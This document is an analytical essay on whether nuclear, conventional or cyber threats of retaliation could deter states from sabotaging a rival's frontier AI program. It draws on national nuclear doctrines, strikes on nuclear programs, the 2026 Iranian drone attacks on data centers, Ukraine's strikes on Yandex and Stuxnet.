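Russia lowered its threshold for nuclear use in November 2024. Its earlier policy allowed a nuclear response to conventional aggression only when the existence of the state was in danger, while the new one requires only a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. The loss of an AI program would not threaten Russia's territory, but Moscow might claim that it threatened Russian sovereignty if a rival was close to using AI to dominate it. Because the clause specifies "conventional weapons", it would fit a missile strike much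 better than a cyberattack. A separate clause on attacks against infrastructure has no such requirement, but it applies only if the damage would hinder Russia's nuclear forces. Both clauses allow a nuclear response without committing Russia to one.

A Chinese nuclear response to AI sabotage would break the pledge Beijing has made since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. Some outsiders doubt that the pledge would hold under pressure. The Pentagon has suggested in its annual reports on the Chinese military that China might consider a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or had effects comparable to a nuclear strike. These doubts could make a saboteur somewhat more cautious, but China cannot encourage them without undermining a policy it presents as proof of its restraint.

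French policy could cover AI sabotage most easily, because it applies whatever form an attack takes and the president alone decides what counts as a vital interest. President Macron said in March 2026 that France's red lines are not clear and cannot be. He also said that the country's vital interests extend beyond its borders, though he offered its European partners no strict guarantee. France would still have to attribute the sabotage to a state, because the policy covers only state aggression. France also reserves the option of a single nuclear strike, short of inflicting massive damage, to warn an attacker that the nature of the conflict has changed.

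British policy is nearly as vague, except for one clause on new technology. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their treaty obligations, but may review the promise if "emerging technologies" could have an impact comparable to weapons of mass destruction. AI might well qualify. But the clause concerns threats to Britain from new technology, so it does not cover attacks on British technology. The American right to adjust assurances also concerns threats from new technology.

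Lewis warned in 2018 that other countries might copy the American approach. Russia's lower threshold is consistent with that warning, but the war in Ukraine is a much more likely explanation, because Moscow adopted the threshold while Western governments were arming Ukraine.

### Four attacks on an American AI program

A rival that corrupted a training run would probably be safe from nuclear retaliation under the 2018 wording. The building, the power supply and the people would be unharmed, and the company could restart from an earlier copy of the model. The case for calling this a strategic attack would depend on how the lost months might affect the balance of power, which nobody could establish at the time. Attribution could also take weeks or months, as Defense One's *How to Keep a Cyberattack from Turning into Nuclear War?* (2018) warns.

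Destroying one data center with a missile would clearly be an attack on civilian infrastructure, which is one of the review's examples. It would still be unlikely to qualify as "significant" and "strategic", let alone as an extreme circumstance. If it did, so would the bombing of any large factory, and a policy that broad would not be credible. Deaths at the site would strengthen the case for a military response but would not make a nuclear one much more likely. The attack might qualify if the site contained most of the country's advanced chips or also supported military operations, but then the loss would go well beyond one building.

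A campaign that disabled all the large sites could plausibly qualify. It would hit civilian infrastructure across the country, and its strategic purpose would be to change which state dominates the other. Banks, hospitals and government offices that rent computing power from the same companies might also lose service. Whether the circumstances were extreme would depend on the method of attack. If Mazarr is right that there are hundreds of targets, destroying them with missiles would be one of the largest attacks ever made on the US, and a president would consider nuclear options whether or not the buildings contained AI. A cyber campaign that left the buildings standing and killed nobody would be a much weaker case, even if it delayed AI development for just as long.

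The clearest case is an attack that also disables the power grid or nuclear command. A long blackout would kill people by shutting down hospitals, heating and water supplies. Even so, John Rood, the Pentagon's policy chief in 2018, refused to say whether the US would answer a cyberattack on the grid with nuclear weapons, and told reporters that US policy had no "automaticity", Sisk reported. The review names nuclear command and control, and a president who lost contact with the nuclear forces might suspect that a nuclear attack was coming.

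In that last case, the attack would qualify because of the power or command systems, even if it did not touch a data center. The wording therefore protects an AI program best when the program shares infrastructure with something more vital. A government could exploit this by running its missile-warning software in the same buildings as its training runs. That would be dangerous, because an attack meant only to slow AI research could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. It would also make the buildings a more legitimate military target.

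Lewis sees a problem even with threatening nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack on nuclear command, the case the review names most clearly. If the attack succeeded, the president would have fewer forces available and might not know which ones still worked. If it failed, nobody would have died, and a nuclear response would look wildly excessive. The threat is also hard to reconcile with the law of armed conflict, which the review says any nuclear operation would follow. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis, it is hard to imagine how starting a nuclear war over a cyberattack on civilian infrastructure could be necessary or proportionate.

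### The commitment trap and the warning to Iraq

The political scientist Scott Sagan identified another danger of such threats in *The Commitment Trap* (2000), an article about using nuclear threats to deter chemical and biological attacks. He argued that a president who makes a nuclear threat stakes his own reputation and his country's on it. If the attack happens anyway, he may feel obliged to use nuclear weapons to preserve the credibility of later threats, even if he would not otherwise have considered it. The threat may prevent some attacks, but it makes each remaining attack more likely to end in nuclear war.

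Suppose that without a nuclear threat, there is a 10% chance of a major attack on the AI program and a 1% chance that the US would respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.1%. A firm threat might cut the chance of attack to 5% but raise the chance of a nuclear response to an attack to 10%. The AI program would be safer, but the overall chance of nuclear use would rise to 0.5%. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how much worse a nuclear war would be than losing the program, and most people would say it would be much worse.

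The standard test case is the American warning to Iraq before the Gulf War. In a letter dated January 5, 1991, President George H. W. Bush told Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or supported terrorism against the coalition. Bush did not mention nuclear weapons. James Baker, his secretary of state, later wrote that he had deliberately left the Iraqis with the impression that they might face nuclear retaliation.

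Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons, and some Iraqi officials later attributed this to fear of a nuclear response. But Baker had also warned that the US would overthrow the regime if Iraq used them, and Saddam may have feared that more. Coalition bombing would have made the weapons hard to use in any case. Iraq did set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and its agents attempted terrorist attacks abroad. The same letter had warned against all these acts, so it deterred at most some of them.

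Bush avoided the commitment trap over the oil wells. His threat of "a terrible price" was vague enough that he could treat the conventional war already under way as fulfilling it. He and his advisers later revealed in their memoirs that he had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. A president who had hinted at nuclear retaliation for AI sabotage could probably avoid the trap in the same way, by ordering a conventional strike and declaring that it fulfilled the threat. But rivals know from the memoirs that at least one American nuclear hint was a bluff. Sagan worried that these disclosures would encourage later presidents to make stronger threats, which would be harder to back out of.

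### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that much of this restraint comes from a norm that developed after Hiroshima, as leaders came to see nuclear use as morally unacceptable as well as risky. Other scholars think leaders held back mostly out of prudence, because they feared retaliation or did not want to set a precedent. The difference matters to a saboteur because a moral norm would restrain the victim even when it could use nuclear weapons at little risk, while prudence might not.

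Surveys suggest that the public's aversion to nuclear strikes is partly practical. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. Only about a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely as a conventional one to destroy the laboratory, but about half did when it was twice as likely. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a hypothetical war that Iran had started, in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 60% of respondents approved of ending the war with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians in an Iranian city.

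Respondents to Allison and colleagues' survey were more averse to nuclear use, perhaps because the target was an ordinary munitions factory rather than a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. These studies suggest that Americans accept nuclear use more readily when it would save American lives or achieve something conventional weapons could not. None of them supports a general claim that the public would forbid it.

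Neither reason would usually apply to AI sabotage. If the attack killed few people and no war was already under way, a nuclear strike would endanger American lives rather than save them. Conventional weapons could also destroy most of the bases used in the attack. Public support for a nuclear response would therefore probably be low, and a saboteur could expect that. But the saboteur could not rely on public opinion to prevent a nuclear strike, because a US president has sole authority to order one.

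### Ukraine's strikes on Russian bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones that its agents had hidden in trucks and launched from close by. The drones hit long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. American officials reportedly estimated that about 20 were hit, and about 10 of those destroyed. Russia responded with heavy missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, like many it had launched before, and did not use nuclear weapons.

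Russia lost several bombers to the strikes in one day but did not respond with nuclear weapons, even though its policy allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical military infrastructure. A bomber that can carry nuclear weapons matters much more to a nuclear power's security than a data center does, so a saboteur might reason that the US would not start a nuclear war over a training site.

The case partly supports the inference. It shows that damaging a nuclear power's strategic forces does not automatically lead to nuclear retaliation, even when that power's stated policy allows it. It also shows that a nuclear power may prefer to retaliate in other ways if it can, and the US would have many other ways to respond to the loss of a data center.

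But Russia's policy did not clearly call for a nuclear response. The infrastructure clause applies only if the damage would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, and the strikes left its missile submarines and land-based missiles untouched. Russia had also been using these bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine, so it could see the attack as part of the existing war instead of an attempt to disarm it. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Russia would respond if it thought it was about to lose its ability to retaliate, or if it were losing an AI race that it believed would decide its future.

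The episode also does not show that nuclear threats are useless. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had less to fear from further escalation than a country at peace. By contrast, Western governments restricted the weapons they gave Ukraine for much of the war, partly because they feared a wider conflict with Russia. A great power considering sabotage in peacetime would be more like those governments than like Ukraine.

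### Whether ambiguous threats have deterred cyberattacks

Hendrycks and Khoja view nuclear threats more favorably. They argue that ambiguity can aid deterrence. In support, they claim that US generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force.

The public record supports a weaker version of the claim. When asked in 2009 about nuclear responses to cyberattacks, General Kevin Chilton, then the commander of US nuclear forces, said that he would not take any option off the table. Selva went a little further in his 2018 remarks by listing the consequences that would make a cyberattack grave enough for the US to reserve the right to respond, but he also denied that the policy supported a nuclear attack "based on cyber". Both generals kept the option open, but neither indicated that they would use it, and the decision would belong to the president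 in any case.

The claim that the threat has worked is harder to support. The survival of the US power grid would be strong evidence if rivals had badly wanted to attack it, had been able to, and had expected no other punishment. It is weaker evidence if an attack was unlikely even without the threat.

The absence of attacks on the grid is probably only weak evidence that nuclear threats prevent them. Suppose someone initially believes there is a 50% chance that the threats reliably prevent attacks. If an attack would have been 80% likely without the threats, its absence should raise that person's confidence to about 83%. If an attack would have been only 10% likely, confidence should rise to just 53%. The second figure is probably nearer the truth, because a peacetime blackout would have gained Russia or China very little and could have led to sanctions, cyber retaliation or conventional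 war. The risk of any of these could have deterred them without a nuclear threat.

Comparing the US with Ukraine gives weak evidence about whether nuclear weapons deter attacks on a power grid. Hackers whom Western governments have linked to Russian military intelligence cut off power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, which suggests that Russia was willing to attack the grid of a country without nuclear weapons. But Ukraine also had a much weaker army and economy than the US, and Russia was already supporting a war there, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of nuclear weapons.

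Ambiguity also carries a risk that Hendrycks and Khoja do not weigh here. A rival that does not know which acts would trigger retaliation may provoke it by mistake, and the victim may blame the wrong state. CyberScoop quotes Ernest Moniz, energy secretary under Obama, who asked whether the US could quickly and confidently identify a country that had attacked its grid. He feared that nuclear use would become much more likely if Russia, China, India and Pakistan adopted similar policies.

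The evidence that vague nuclear threats would protect an AI program is weaker still, because a rival might gain a great deal from stopping an American superintelligence. Even if such threats do protect the grid, they may have deterred only rivals that had little desire to attack it.

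## Conventional military retaliation

Conventional missiles and bombs would let the victim do serious damage without being the first to use nuclear weapons. In the earlier example, a conventional strike caused harm of 200, but the threat to launch it was hard to believe because it carried a 2% risk of a much wider war. The victim can change both the harm and the risk by choosing a different target or weapon.

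### Four kinds of target

The most direct way to reply in kind is to bomb the saboteur's data centers. The choice of target would make the motive obvious, and a night attack on a building with a small staff might kill few people. But like any reply in kind, it would barely hurt a country that had little AI or mainly wanted both programs to slow down.

The victim could instead hit the forces that carried out the sabotage. The US did something similar in April 2017, when it fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base from which, it said, aircraft had launched a chemical attack three days earlier. Such a strike is the easiest to defend legally, and it may prevent a second attack. It works much better against missile units and air bases than against hackers. In 2013 the security company Mandiant traced a Chinese military hacking unit to a twelve-story office building in Shanghai. Destroying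 such a building could kill hundreds of people in the middle of a city, and hackers elsewhere could keep working.

Other military targets give the victim more freedom. It could sink a warship or destroy a remote radar station, choosing a valuable target with few people nearby and no role in nuclear operations. In April 1988, four days after an Iranian mine nearly sank an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, the US Navy attacked two Iranian oil platforms used as military posts and sank or crippled several Iranian vessels. Iran fought back that day, but the exchange did not grow into a wider war. Everyone could see how the attack on the ships related to the mine, but sinking a warship over a ruined training run would lack such an obvious connection.

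The last option is to strike the saboteur's bases, ports or data centers in a third country. This keeps the fighting off both homelands, but some victims would have more to strike than others. The US has bases across Asia and the Middle East, and American companies own data centers there, while China has very few military bases abroad. The strike would also be an attack on the host country, which would have its own reasons to respond or to ask the foreign forces to leave.

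### Reaching the other side's territory

The US can reach most of China with conventional weapons. Its submarines carry cruise missiles with a range of about 1,600 kilometers, and its bombers can fly from American soil, as they did in June 2025, when B-2s flew from Missouri to bomb Iran and returned without landing. China's air defenses are much stronger than Iran's were by then, and China has put several of its large computing hubs deep inland, in regions such as Ningxia and Guizhou. The US could probably destroy a few of these sites, but it might lose aircraft and crews over China, which would increase the pressure to escalate.

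China had no comparable reach until recently. Kim and Colby's *No Sanctuary*, written before Colby took charge of Pentagon policy, reports that China's options for attacking the American homeland used to be limited to cyber operations and strategic nuclear weapons. It finds evidence of several newer options that China already has or will probably have within a decade, including missiles hidden in shipping containers, nuclear-powered submarines, long-range aircraft and intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads.

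Some of these weapons would be useful only once. A merchant ship off the West Coast could fire missiles from its containers, but the US would probably destroy it soon afterward. China could keep firing missiles from silos or trucks deep in its interior throughout a war, although these missiles cost more and it would have fewer of them. If China attacked an American training site from a container ship, and the US retaliated against the forces responsible by sinking the ship, China would lose a weapon it already expected to lose. It would still have the missiles in its interior, which could attack the site once it was rebuilt.

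Kim and Colby list retaliation for American strikes on mainland China as one reason China might strike the American homeland. They think strikes on the homeland might weaken public support for a war but could also unite Americans, as Pearl Harbor did. Their study assumes a large regional war and leaves out threats made only to coerce, so it is better evidence of what China could do than of what it would do after losing a data center. Still, an American president who bombed a site in China could not rule out a Chinese strike on the United States.

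### Mistaking a conventional strike for a nuclear one

Satellites can detect the heat of a ballistic missile launch, and radars can then track the missile, so a government can estimate where it will land and how many others are coming. These sensors can't show whether the warhead is nuclear. The government learns that only when the warhead arrives, about half an hour after launch for an intercontinental missile. In the 2000s, Congress refused to fund a Pentagon plan to put conventional warheads on some Trident submarine missiles, largely because Russia might have mistaken one for a nuclear Trident. American commanders would face the same problem if China had conventional intercontinental missiles.

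Cruise missiles fly low, and the target may not see them until they explode, so it may have little time to mistake them for nuclear weapons. But some bombers that launch conventional cruise missiles can also launch nuclear ones, and a government that detects the bombers first has to guess which kind they carry. The number and direction of the weapons help it judge. Two missiles heading for a data center in Guizhou do not look like an attempt to destroy China's nuclear forces, but two hundred heading for missile bases might.

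Even a small chance that the saboteur misidentifies the missiles can make a strike too dangerous. In the earlier example, the victim would gain from a conventional strike only if the risk of a wider war was below 0.2%. If there is a 1% chance that the saboteur mistakes the missiles for nuclear ones, and a one-in-five chance that it then responds with nuclear weapons, the risk of nuclear war from this mistake alone is 0.2%. Any other way the strike could escalate would push the risk above the limit.

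The danger is greater if the target has a nuclear role. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, warns that China could interpret American strikes on its DF-21 or DF-26 missile forces as attacks on its nuclear deterrent, because these missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Its article, reposted by thereport.live as *Is the U.S. Ready for War With China?*, notes that China often keeps both kinds of DF-26 warhead on the same base, and that it had about 600 operational nuclear warheads in 2024, compared with an estimated 3,700 for the US. A country with fewer warheads has more reason to fear losing them, and that fear might lead Chinese leaders to use theirs early in a conflict.

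China would face the same difficulty if it were the victim. The US keeps its B-2s at a base in Missouri, and they can carry both nuclear and conventional bombs. If B-2s had destroyed a Chinese data center, a Chinese strike on those aircraft would also hit part of the US nuclear force. The 2018 review lists such a strike among the attacks that might bring a nuclear response. RAND's report series *Denial Without Disaster* covers how US bombers could be effective in a war over Taiwan without provoking Chinese nuclear first use.

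A careful victim would therefore use a few weapons against a target with no nuclear role, and might warn the saboteur first, but such a strike also does less harm. Suppose the victim directly loses 10 by striking and runs a 0.2% risk of a wider war, for a total expected loss of 30. Since retaliating is worth 40 to the victim, the saboteur might put the chance of a strike at 90%. If the strike does 80 in harm, the expected punishment is 0.7 × 0.9 × 80, or about 50, still less than the saboteur's expected gain of 60. As with the cyber reply, the harm would have to exceed about 95 to deter the saboteur, so the victim would need a more valuable target that it could hit just as safely.

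### How states have answered attacks on nuclear programs

No state has bombed another's frontier AI program. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs, which are also expensive, concentrated in a few places, and frightening to rivals because of what they might produce later.

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Iraq did not retaliate militarily at the time. It was in the first year of a war with Iran, and its missiles could not reach Israel. The UN Security Council condemned the attack. Iraq's more lasting response was to build a larger and more secret program. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined attempt to get a bomb. Iraq did fire about 40 missiles at Israel during the Gulf War ten years later, some toward Israel's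 reactor at Dimona. Its main aim, however, was to draw Israel into the war and split the coalition against Iraq.

Syria did not retaliate after Israel bombed a reactor in its eastern desert in September 2007. It denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared the site. Syria's forces were much weaker than Israel's, and acknowledging the loss would have exposed a secret nuclear project. Israel made restraint easier by not officially claiming the attack until 2018, so President Assad did not have to explain his inaction to the public. A government could similarly avoid pressure to retaliate by concealing a corrupted training run, but it could hardly conceal a fire at a well-known company's data center.

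Iran's retaliation in June 2025 shows how much the attacker's identity matters. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists on June 13, and Iran responded the same day. Over the next twelve days it fired about 550 ballistic missiles and roughly 1,000 drones at Israel, killing around 30 people. On June 22 the US joined in and bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A day later, Iran gave advance notice and then fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, killing nobody. Iran said it had used as many missiles as the US had used bombs, and a ceasefire followed within a day.

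Iran's strike on Al Udeid met most of the conditions for a safe conventional reply. The base was a military target in a third country, Iran gave warning, and the number of missiles showed that Iran intended a proportionate response. The strike also did very little harm. Iran had strong reasons to avoid a longer war with the US, which could do it far more damage than Israel alone, and its leaders may have wanted mainly to show their own public that they had responded. This could encourage a powerful saboteur, because Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, a regional rival, but made only a token reply to a superpower.

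Iran's restraint ended after the US and Israel attacked its military and senior leaders in February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East, according to *Data Center Warfare*. The campaign against Iran was broader than an attack on nuclear sites. CSBA's *The Arsenal as the Battlefield* describes the attacks on Iran's military industry as a departure from recent American practice, which had moved away from large-scale industrial bombing since the Second World War. Once the attack extended to its leaders and arms factories, the Iranian government had less to gain from moderation. Iran's mild reply in 2025 may also have made a second attack look less risky to Washington, but the US had other reasons to attack, and a single case cannot show how much each one mattered.

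### Whether fear of retaliation protected nuclear programs

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state seeking nuclear weapons had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states had divergent foreign policy interests. They argue that states will accept serious consequences to stop a nuclear program that they find threatening enough.

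This is discouraging for a government that hopes to protect its AI program with threats, since a rival afraid of superintelligence could easily feel threatened enough. But the study groups attacks that governments considered and abandoned with attacks they carried out. If fear of retaliation mattered, it would often have led governments to abandon their plans, and an analysis that combines the two groups would not show that effect.

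Two abandoned plans to attack nuclear facilities suggest that the threat of retaliation did matter. In the early 1980s, India considered bombing Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Pakistan reportedly warned that it would attack Indian nuclear sites in return, including the reactors at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay. India held back, and in 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. In 1994 the Clinton administration planned a strike on North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, and American planners expected hundreds of thousands of casualties if the strike led to war. A diplomatic agreement then removed the immediate reason to attack, so nobody can say how much the artillery contributed to the decision not to strike.

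In both cases, the weaker country made the threat that mattered, and that threat was conventional. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 could not threaten anything similar. This fits the idea that attackers choose victims who cannot hit back hard, though four cases are too few to prove it. The two threats also show how much harm a deterrent threat may need to carry. An attack on the Trombay reactors might have spread radioactive material over a major city, and shelling Seoul would have killed people from the first hour. Destroying a data center would do neither, so a threat to bomb data centers in return is much weaker than the threat that may have restrained India.

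### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

The 2026 war brought attacks on data centers themselves. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two sites in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to companies and governments. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region, each with its own power and cooling. Amazon had designed the system to survive the loss of one zone. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruption.

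AWS said a drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the site because AWS hosted American military work there, a claim AWS declined to comment on. Both accounts could be true, since a drone aimed at the building may have missed. An Air Force contractor told the defense news site DefenseScoop that the US keeps classified work of this kind in American-only facilities, though he thought the strikes might have affected some contractors' data.

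Some of the damage was permanent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that AWS concluded in September that it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged facilities. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent losses for customers in both countries. Most customers had backups or could still copy their data, and resumed work elsewhere.

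An American reply to these strikes is hard to identify because US forces were already attacking Iran when the drones hit. On March 11 a strike hit a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the Revolutionary Guard and the army. Those records made the site a useful target in any case, so the strike was not necessarily a reply in kind. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, written by Emily Harding soon afterward, urges the US to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country, and to answer the first test of that policy with "decisive force". Harding evidently did not think the US had already responded that way.

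On the day of the Bank Sepah strike, a news outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 facilities in the region belonging to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. About a month after the first attack, another damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. The UAE is reportedly reviewing the plans for Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus that Iran has threatened.

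These attacks are poor evidence that conventional retaliation cannot protect data centers, because Iran had less to lose than a country at peace would. The US and Israel had already killed Iranian leaders and were bombing the country, so Iran was already suffering much of the punishment that might otherwise have deterred it. Only the additional harm that would follow from attacking a data center could still deter Iran, and that may have been small.

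### Ukraine's answer to Russian attacks

In early October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Over the previous month, Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications, including targets in central Kyiv. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strikes, but said that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion", according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. This is a rare example of a government retaliating in kind for attacks on its data centers.

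The first strike sent an unclear signal because it hit the Sasovo site southeast of Moscow, which shares its grounds with a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defense industry. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish which one Ukraine had meant to hit. A strike on a second Yandex site, at Kaluga, and Zelensky's remark soon made the purpose clear. A victim that wants its retaliation to send a clear message should avoid targets it might have attacked for other reasons.

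The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation services in Russia. They may also slow its AI work, because the damaged sites housed Yandex's supercomputers, which were built around American A100 chips. Sanctions make even old chips like these hard for Russia to replace, so the loss probably did more harm than their age suggests. A rich country with its own chip supply would recover much faster from the same loss.

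Neither side backed down immediately after the Yandex strikes. The following week, Ukraine hit another data center, which Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Ukraine has been moving its digital infrastructure underground, and Russian businesses have discussed building data centers in friendly countries. A specific Russian response to the Yandex strikes would be hard to identify because Russia was already attacking Ukrainian data centers. It was similarly hard to tell whether Russia's mass attack on Ukraine after the June 2025 strikes on Russian bombers was a response to them. A week is far too short to show whether strikes that mirror Russia's own will make it more cautious.

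### What a great power might do differently

Most of these cases occurred during wars, which makes retaliation look easier than it would be in peacetime. Ukraine took little extra risk by hitting Yandex, because Russia was already bombing its cities. If the US lost a training site in peacetime, it would have to decide whether to start a war. Two of the attacks on nuclear programs, in Iraq and Syria, came when the attacker and the target were not fighting each other, and neither target retaliated at the time.

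Iraq and Syria had few means of hurting Israel, while the US and China could each hit the other's forces, bases and economy many times over. Neither would hold back for lack of weapons. But both also have nuclear arsenals, unlike the countries whose nuclear programs were attacked in the cases above. Either country, if sabotaged, would therefore be more able to strike back than those countries were but would have more reason to fear doing so, and the historical record does not show which would matter more.

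The targets also differ in value. The AWS sites mostly ran ordinary cloud services. A university close to the Kremlin has put Russian AI three to five years behind the US and China, while Sberbank claims a gap of six to nine months. Either way, nobody expected Yandex to produce the system that would decide the balance of power. A government that believed it had lost such a system would have a stronger motive to retaliate than Ukraine or the UAE had, and its attacker would have a stronger motive to risk retaliation.

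### American strikes on Chinese AGI facilities

In the August 2026 CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considered a case in which the US would sabotage China's AI program. He assumes a world in which AGI is near or already exists, but doesn't predict that it will arrive. He recommends that the US run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

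In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes calls kinetic attack the final option, the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate, though the article's headline reads like a call for war. He also writes that bombing would cross a major threshold in US-China relations, according to *Съветник на Обама*, an article from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg. The article criticizes the report for not considering how China would probably respond to having its data centers bombed.

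China could choose any of the four kinds of target. American bases in Japan and on Guam are within range of its missiles, so striking the forces that had bombed it, or others nearby, would be easiest militarily. But a strike in Japan would bring in an American ally, and Guam is American territory. Hitting US-owned data centers in the Gulf would avoid both problems, and Iran has shown that drones can do it, but the host countries are China's trading partners. Attacking training sites in the continental US would match the original attack most closely, but it would require the newer weapons that Kim and Colby describe, whose warheads the US might mistake for nuclear ones.

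Some of Stokes's own arguments weaken the case for bombing. He thinks AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might sometimes be unworkable. He also thinks its arrival might not be sudden or observable. The US could therefore bomb too late, or destroy a system that would never have given China much of an advantage.

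In the earlier model, deterrence depends heavily on how likely the US thinks it is that Chinese AGI would bring dominance. Suppose preventing Chinese dominance is worth 1,000 to the US, and a missile strike has a 90% chance of success. China would certainly know who was responsible and would have an 80% chance of retaliating. Retaliation would do 200 in direct harm to the US and carry a 2% chance of a war that would do 10,000 in harm. The expected punishment is therefore 0.8 × (200 + 200), or 320. If Chinese AGI were certain to bring dominance, the expected gain from the strike would be 900, and the US would attack. If the US thought the chance of dominance was below about 36%, the expected gain would be less than 320, and the same Chinese threat would deter it.

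*Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, called talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also made an implicit threat, pointing out that both countries are nuclear powers and adding that what this means "needs no elaboration". The editorial suggests that Beijing would treat the loss of a data center as more than a commercial matter, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything, least of all to breaking its no-first-use pledge.

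Stokes expects covert methods to provoke much less retaliation. He writes that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", partly because states already tolerate much hacking as normal behavior short of war.

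## Cyber retaliation

The same tolerance for hacking would make a cyber reply easy to order. A president who approves one risks no pilots, does not have to announce it and can hope the other side treats it as routine. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off airstrikes at the last minute but reportedly let a cyberattack on Iranian military computers go ahead. A saboteur should therefore expect a cyber reply more than any other. The victim would find it much harder to threaten one convincingly beforehand, or to make it damaging enough to deter.

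### Why cyber weapons make poor threats

Hackers have to get into a network before they can damage it, and that can take months or years. If a government starts looking for a way into the saboteur's power company only after it has lost its AI program, it may be unable to strike back this way for a long time. Hackers can also lose access they already have. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small change to the target's software or settings can shut them out, perhaps without their noticing. A Pentagon advisory board warned in 2017 that a government can't store cyber weapons, as it does guided missiles, and be confident that they will work later.

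Bahrami and colleagues also describe a trade-off that the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer calls the "subversive trilemma". Hackers who want more speed, damage or control over the effects usually have to give up some of the other two. A victim that wants to reply quickly and severely therefore risks causing effects it did not intend.

The effects of cyberattacks often don't last. Russia launched cyberattacks on Ukraine's communications and energy networks at the start of its 2022 invasion, and Ukraine soon recovered. Brief disruption can still help an army that is about to attack, but a saboteur that expects only a few days of disruption has less reason to hold back. In its 2023 cyber strategy, the Pentagon conceded that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation have little deterrent effect on their own.

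### Stuxnet and Iran's response

The closest precedent for cyber retaliation for sabotage of a strategic program is Iran's response to Stuxnet. The US and Israel began their covert campaign against Iran's nuclear program in 2007, according to a timeline by Anderson and Sadjadpour for the Carnegie Endowment. Stuxnet made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, break down at the Natanz plant while the control room's displays looked normal. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of them, mostly in late 2009 and early 2010. The Hill's *Snowden file* puts the loss at nearly a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, while MIRI puts it at 11%. Both fit a loss of about 1,000, the first as a share of the centrifuges Iran was running and the second as a share of the almost 9,000 it had installed, about half of which were running.

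Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Skeptics pointed out that Iran replaced the broken machines within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than the year before.

Iran did not know at first that anyone had attacked it. A security company in Belarus discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010, after it had spread beyond Natanz, and researchers worked out its purpose over the following months. Iranian officials suspected the US and Israel. The New York Times first described the joint operation in detail in June 2012, using accounts from participants. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation.

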